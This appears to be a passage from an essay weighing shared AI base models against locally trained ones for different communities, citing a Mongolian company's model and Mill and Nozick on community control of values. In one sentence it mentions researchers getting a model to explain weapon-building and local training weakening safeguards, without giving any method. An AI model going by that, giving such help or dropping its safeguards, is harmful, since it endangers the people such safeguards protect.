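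Some communities have little choice but to share a base model. Egune AI, a Mongolian company, built its own model because foreign chatbots handled Mongolian badly. Its founder told Thorbecke that the first version, released in 2023, wrote Mongolian poetry very well, "but its general knowledge was almost zero". A much larger model followed, but by September 2025 Egune had only about 20,000 daily users and was still trying to make a profit. A patient in Ulaanbaatar may be safer relying on a foreign model's medical knowledge, even if it has the same errors as other versions of that model, than on a local model that avoids some of those errors but makes many more mistakes overall.

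A shared base also lets communities share safeguards. If researchers find a way to make Llama explain how to build a weapon, one set of corrective examples can help every project built on Llama. Local training can weaken such safeguards, so each community would have to retest its version. A shared base may also help communities understand each other. Two governments negotiating over fishing rights can concentrate on their actual disagreements if their models summarise the treaty in the same way, but neither government will notice if both models misread it.

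Deeper diversity has its own dangers. A community that fully controlled its model's values could train it to tell a beaten wife to obey her husband. A base model that leans towards individual rights might be her best protection, and anyone who wants communities to be able to override the base model's values has to accept that some would remove that protection.

Neither Mill nor Nozick easily justifies such a community. Mill defends experiments in living only if they don't injure others, and he mainly wanted freedom for individuals, whom he thought custom could oppress as badly as any government. A national model that taught everyone in a country the same deference might increase variety between countries while reducing it within them. Nozick is more permissive and allows communities to restrict what their members read and how they live, but only if people join voluntarily and can leave, and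 a fourteen-year-old girl meets neither condition.

One compromise is to have every version keep a short list of protections and leave communities wide freedom over the rest. Such a list covers only harms its writers thought of, so it would help the wife, because they already know that husbands beat wives, but not the seasonal workers, whom nobody thought to include. Relying on the base model's own leanings has the same weakness, since its maker corrected only the harms it recognised. A community's harmful values mainly hurt its own members, often severely, while a blind spot in a widely used base model affects people in every community that adopts it.

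Making sure people can learn about their alternatives would address both dangers without requiring communities to agree on much else. A version could advise the daughter with the scholarship to respect her parents' refusal. If she asked, it could still tell her truthfully that others in her tradition would advise her to go, and how to reach them.
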